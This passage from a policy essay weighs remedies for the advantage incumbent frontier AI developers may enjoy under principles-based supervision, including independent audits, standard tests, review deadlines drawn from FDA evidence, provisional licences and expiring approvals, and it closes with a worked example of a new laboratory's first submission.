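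Auditors paid by the developers they audit have a reason to keep those developers happy, especially established clients. An auditor that criticises a laboratory it expects to audit every year for $5 million risks much more income than one that criticises a start-up buying a single audit. This problem will arise soon, because the companies that signed the White House accord will choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A public body could, for instance, assign the auditors and charge developers fees in proportion to their revenue, which would also make audits cheaper for entrants.

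Familiarity, as well as money, may make an auditor less strict. An auditor who has examined the same laboratory for five years knows where it keeps its records and which managers give straight answers. Like the regulator in Carpenter's model, the auditor may be satisfied with fewer checks. Frontier AI audits are too new to show whether this happens. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and industry. They also want an accreditation scheme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Most of these safeguards deal with money and influence. To deal with familiarity, the accrediting body could have a second auditor repeat a random sample of checks without seeing the first one's conclusions.

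Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. The paper's proposal still has an advantage over relying on a supervisor's impressions, because an audit leaves a record that others can check.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes adding a legal incentive. The government would license several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and it would protect developers from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of their models.

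If certifiers competed, an entrant that one of them misjudged could apply to another. Any developer could also look for the most lenient certifier, though Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete. The legal protection that comes with certification could be particularly valuable to a young company that one lawsuit might bankrupt. However, if certification is expensive, only incumbents will have this protection. People harmed by misuse might also find it harder to get compensation, and a certified developer would have less financial reason to do more than its certifier required.

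### The same tests for everyone

A supervisor can rely less on its opinion of a developer when tests can answer its questions about the model. It could run the same tests on every frontier model and promise to accept the results regardless of who made the model. Drug regulators ask for fairly standard evidence from clinical trials, yet the FDA still approved familiar firms' drugs sooner, so standard tests would probably reduce the effect of trust without removing it.

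If the supervisor publishes its test questions, developers can train models to answer them, and a pass no longer means much. If it keeps them secret, a developer that has been through three reviews will still have a better idea of what they contain than a newcomer. The supervisor could publish a description of each test with a few examples, then replace some of the questions after every review.

The package will also miss dangers nobody foresaw when writing it, so the supervisor needs the power to add a test when a model works in an unusual way. This reintroduces discretion, which may affect entrants more because new methods are more likely to come from new firms. Requiring the supervisor to explain each extra test in writing would make it easier to see whether entrants get more of them.

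### Published decisions and model safety cases

Published decisions would weaken the first premise by settling recurring questions in advance. A useful decision would state which claims the supervisor rejected and what evidence would have changed its mind. It would also show how far the supervisor relied on the developer's record, so that others could challenge that reliance.

The best evidence for this remedy is Stern's finding that approval times for medical devices fell by about 40% after the FDA published guidance. If an AI decision would need so much redaction that little useful remained, the supervisor could instead write a complete safety case for an imaginary developer, with notes on why each piece of evidence is strong enough. Some companies would copy the wording without doing the analysis, so reviewers would still have to inspect the evidence in each company's safety case.

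A newcomer can already learn something from METR's public reviews. METR's objection to Anthropic's staff survey, for example, shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a small survey with coarse questions.

### Deadlines and drug safety

Deadlines target the fourth premise, and Olson's findings on the FDA suggest that they can make a regulator treat firms more equally. But if evidence is still missing when the deadline arrives, the supervisor has to either refuse a model that may be safe or approve one it still has doubts about.

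Some evidence suggests that the FDA approved drugs too hastily as deadlines approached. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined when the agency approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once it had a six-month deadline for priority drugs, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve a waiting drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals did not peak this way before the deadlines existed. The agency had to finish nine reviews in ten on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, but it had much less reason to hurry with a drug that was already late.

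Among 337 drugs approved in the deadline era, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, which alerts doctors to serious risks. They had 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, this would mean about 12% of the drugs approved just before a deadline. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise. The study's standard errors imply that the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32 times those of other drugs.

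FDA reviewers may have had too little time for the last stages of drug review. After the deadlines began, the agency sent fewer drugs to its outside advisory committees, and staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish drug labels.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and obvious factors the analysis had left out. After they dealt with both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". With so few withdrawals, a handful of corrections could easily have that effect.

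Evidence beyond the disputed study also supports caution. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. Rushing therefore looks dangerous even if the 2012 estimates are too high. It also seems to happen without any official deadline, so abolishing deadlines would not prevent it.

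More staff would help. Carpenter and two other researchers, quoted in Psychiatric Times, argue that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep drug reviews efficient without the added risk. They did not want to scrap deadlines altogether, according to the Harvard Gazette. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, which summarizes work by Cohen and colleagues, suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or holding back some of those made in busy periods for a second look. An AI supervisor could adopt the second idea by having another team recheck any approval made in the final two weeks before a deadline. The supervisor should also never treat a missed deadline as approval.

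### When the clock starts

Britain is shortening its deadlines for authorising financial firms. Regulators would have four months instead of six to decide on a complete application, and ten months instead of twelve on an incomplete one, according to HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy Regulatory Environment* (2026). In the government's consultation, 97% of responses supported shorter deadlines and one objected, warning that speed might come before thoroughness. Most respondents were trade bodies and financial firms, which benefit from quick decisions, so their support is weak evidence that the change is safe. Some respondents also asked for a deadline for the PRA's decisions on banks' capital models, which would help lenders that must use fixed risk weights until the PRA approves their models.

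The distinction between complete and incomplete applications matters to newcomers because they are more likely to leave something out. Under the old limits, regulators had twice as long to decide an incomplete application as a complete one, and under the new limits they have two and a half times as long. Salem and Borley (2026), in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, complain that calling an application "incomplete" has become a convenient way for regulators to gain time. They add that the FCA can treat an application without certain minimum information as if it had never been received. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't give figures for how often this happens. They acknowledge that delays have shortened and that the FCA now explains its expectations better.

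A badly designed deadline could help incumbents most, since they know how to submit an application complete enough to start it. To reduce that advantage, an AI supervisor could publish a checklist of what it requires and give itself two weeks to name anything missing. The deadline would then start to run, and the supervisor could pause it only for evidence it had requested in writing.

### Permission in stages

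A supervisor that is not ready to approve a newcomer fully can let it start small. This weakens the fifth premise, because the newcomer can earn money and build a record while it gathers the rest of the evidence it needs. New British banks can already start this way through mobilisation, and the government wants to offer something similar to other financial firms.

HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) describes licences lasting up to 18 months. A firm would have to meet the FCA's conditions only for that period, so it could begin before it had hired all its senior staff or finished its systems. The FCA would limit the amount and type of business and watch the firm more closely than a fully authorised one. The firm would also need to show that it could close in an orderly way. It would have to stop if it did not get full authorisation before the licence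 expired, but the FCA could extend the licence if the firm had applied in good time and the regulator was late.

The licences need an Act of Parliament. At the end of November 2026 a House of Commons committee was still considering the bill, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), so there is no evidence yet of how the licences work.

The nearest precedent is the FCA's regulatory sandbox, where firms try out new products on real customers under supervision. The economist Giulia Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised more capital after they entered. This fits HM Treasury's argument that an early licence could help a firm prove its idea and attract investors. However, the FCA chose which firms to admit, so part of the increase may be investors' response to that choice rather than to anything the firms learned. The increase in funding also doesn't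 show whether customers were safe.

A frontier developer with a provisional licence might offer its model to 200 vetted businesses, only through its own servers, while the supervisor received weekly reports. The developer could switch the model off if something went wrong. A provisional licence should not allow the developer to publish the weights, because it could not switch the model off afterwards. HM Treasury suggests that pension advice would probably be unsuitable for a provisional licence for a similar reason, since the harm might appear only after the licence had expired.

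Keeping a new firm small protects people less in AI than in banking. A cap on deposits limits how much customers can lose, but a single user could misuse a dangerous model, and a thief needs to copy the weights only once. The supervisor would therefore have to resolve the worst risks before the provisional period begins, and could use that period to learn about less severe ones, such as how often the model gives bad advice or how quickly the developer fixes faults.

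### Trust that expires

The remedies so far help entrants catch up, but a supervisor can also require incumbents to prove themselves again, which weakens the third and fourth premises.

One remedy is for the regulator to give less weight to old information. In the earlier example of product tests, a known firm needed five tests and an unknown firm ten. If the regulator halved the weight it gave to its extra knowledge of the known firm each year, that firm would need eight tests after a year without new dealings and nine after two. This is reasonable when staff and methods change quickly, as they do in AI.

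Brundage and colleagues would have audit findings expire after certain events as well as after a set time. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. For instance, if the developer replaced its monitoring software, a finding that monitoring works might lapse while findings on physical security stayed valid. Rechecking only the lapsed findings is cheaper than repeating the whole audit.

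The drug data also give some reason to doubt that past approvals are a good guide to safety. Carpenter and colleagues found that, among the same 337 drugs, those from firms with more earlier approvals did not have fewer problems afterwards. Each earlier approval went with about 3% higher odds of a black-box warning, though this was not significant at the 5% level, and had no clear relationship with withdrawals. Doctors may prescribe large firms' drugs more widely, which would bring more side effects to light. Even so, these figures do not show that the FDA was quicker with familiar firms because their drugs were safer.

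Expiry uses up reviewers' time. An office that can do 12 full reviews a year would have no time left for an entrant if it fully reviewed two new models a year from each of six incumbents. Random checks would take less time, and an incumbent could not predict which claims would be inspected. If the supervisor independently inspected each of the four main claims in an incumbent's safety case with a probability of one in four, it would do an average of one inspection per case, and 68% of cases would get at least one.

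### Appeals and a duty to consider competition

An appeal lets someone other than the original reviewer decide whether a refusal was justified, but it may not help much with delay. In the United States, people affected by an agency's inaction can sue to make it take an action the law requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. But courts will dismiss the case if Congress let the agency decide whether to act. A developer would therefore probably have a stronger claim under a law that sets a deadline for a decision than under one that gives the supervisor discretion to wait until it is satisfied.

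Courts are also slow. Kalshi won its case about a year after the ban, and a frontier model could be out of date in that time. A separate panel of technical reviewers could decide within a month, perhaps without seeing the developer's name. The panel would need the power to request more evidence as well as to overturn a refusal. Otherwise, supervisors worried about losing appeals might approve weak cases.

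A duty to consider competition, like the one the FCA already has, would require the supervisor to think about entrants even when none had complained. Under the plans in HM Treasury's 2026 paper, the FCA and PRA would have to publish long-term strategies at least every five years, and the FCA's would have to take account of its competition duty. The government would also stop requiring both regulators to consider a list of regulatory principles in their day-to-day decisions, a process that produces a lot of paperwork. Only 38% of respondents on this point supported the change without reservation, and 26% opposed it.

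Regular figures on how applications are handled would give a rejected applicant more to rely on than a five-year strategy. The FCA and PRA already publish how quickly they decide applications. An AI supervisor could also report review times, requests for evidence and refusals separately for first-time and repeat applicants. Anyone could then see whether newcomers waited longer, although there might be too few of them for firm conclusions.

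The duty to help new competitors should rank below safety. Before 2008, political pressure to keep Britain competitive made it harder for the FSA to be strict with banks such as HBOS. Such a duty could cause the same problem if ministers judged the supervisor by the number of firms it admitted.

### A laboratory prepares its first submission

A hypothetical new laboratory has raised $3 billion and is about to finish training its first frontier model. It has no sales and spends $80 million a month. A future law requires approval before release, and the supervisor must be 90% confident in the whole safety case.

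The newcomer's case rests on the same four claims as the earlier example of one model from two developers. They concern the model's full abilities, its security and monitoring, the completeness of the evidence, and findings on an earlier version. The supervisor again starts out 66% confident in the case.

The laboratory can improve its position one claim at a time. The figures are invented, and they treat the claims as independent.

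| Step | Effect on the claim | Confidence in the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the case as it stands | 90% for each of four claims | 66% |
| Repeat the tests on the final version | The case no longer relies on an earlier version | 73% |
| Use a host the supervisor has already assessed | Security and monitoring rise to 97% | 79% |
| Have an accredited auditor search the records | Completeness rises to 97% | 85% |
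| Have the supervisor run its standard tests | Full abilities rise to 99% | 93% |

The laboratory can repeat its tests, choose a host and hire an auditor without the supervisor's help, but these steps bring it only to 85%. It passes only if the supervisor offers standard tests and accepts the results. The auditor's reputation also matters. If the supervisor had never heard of the auditor and was only 93% sure that the records were complete, the final figure would be 89%, just short of approval, and an accreditation scheme for auditors could be enough to win it.

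The laboratory should choose its host first, because moving the model later would invalidate some of the auditor's findings. If the audit takes two months and begins after training ends, the wait costs $160 million. Starting the audit during training avoids most of that cost, though the auditor will need to return briefly to check the last records. The laboratory should also ask the supervisor early for a written list of what counts as a complete submission.

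The auditor might find that staff had deleted the results of some failed tests. Reporting this would lower the supervisor's confidence and delay the release. But the supervisor would have good reason to delay, and the laboratory would at least have found the problem before it caused any harm. Once the laboratory had repeated those tests, it could apply for provisional permission to serve a limited group of customers. It could not expect to get permission if the deleted results concerned weapons or the theft of the model.

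If the supervisor approves the model, the laboratory should keep the supervisor's reasons and record every later change to the model. It will need both when the first approval expires.

### Remedies and premises

The table numbers the premises as before: (1) principles leave compliance to the supervisor's judgement; (2) when evidence is incomplete, beliefs about the firm affect that judgement; (3) those beliefs favour incumbents; (4) they bring incumbents material benefits; and (5) those benefits hold back safe entrants. The remedies don't test the sixth premise, that workable rules would entrench incumbents less, but each successful remedy weakens the case for switching to rules.

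| Remedy | Premise it weakens | Who has to act | Main danger for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published decisions and model safety cases | 1 | Supervisor | Developers copy the wording without doing the analysis |
| Review deadlines | 4 | Supervisor or legislature | Reviewers rush their last checks |
| Staged permission | 5 | Usually the legislature | One early user or thief can do great harm |
| Independent audits | 2 | Entrant, if the supervisor accepts the audit | Auditors go easy on clients who pay them |
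| Standard tests | 2 | Supervisor | Developers train for the tests, which also miss new dangers |
| A trusted operator's servers | 3 | Entrant and host | One flaw exposes many developers' models |
| Appeals and a competition duty | 1 and 4 | Legislature | Supervisors approve weak cases under pressure |
| Trust that expires | 3 and 4 | Supervisor | Repeat reviews take time from new models |
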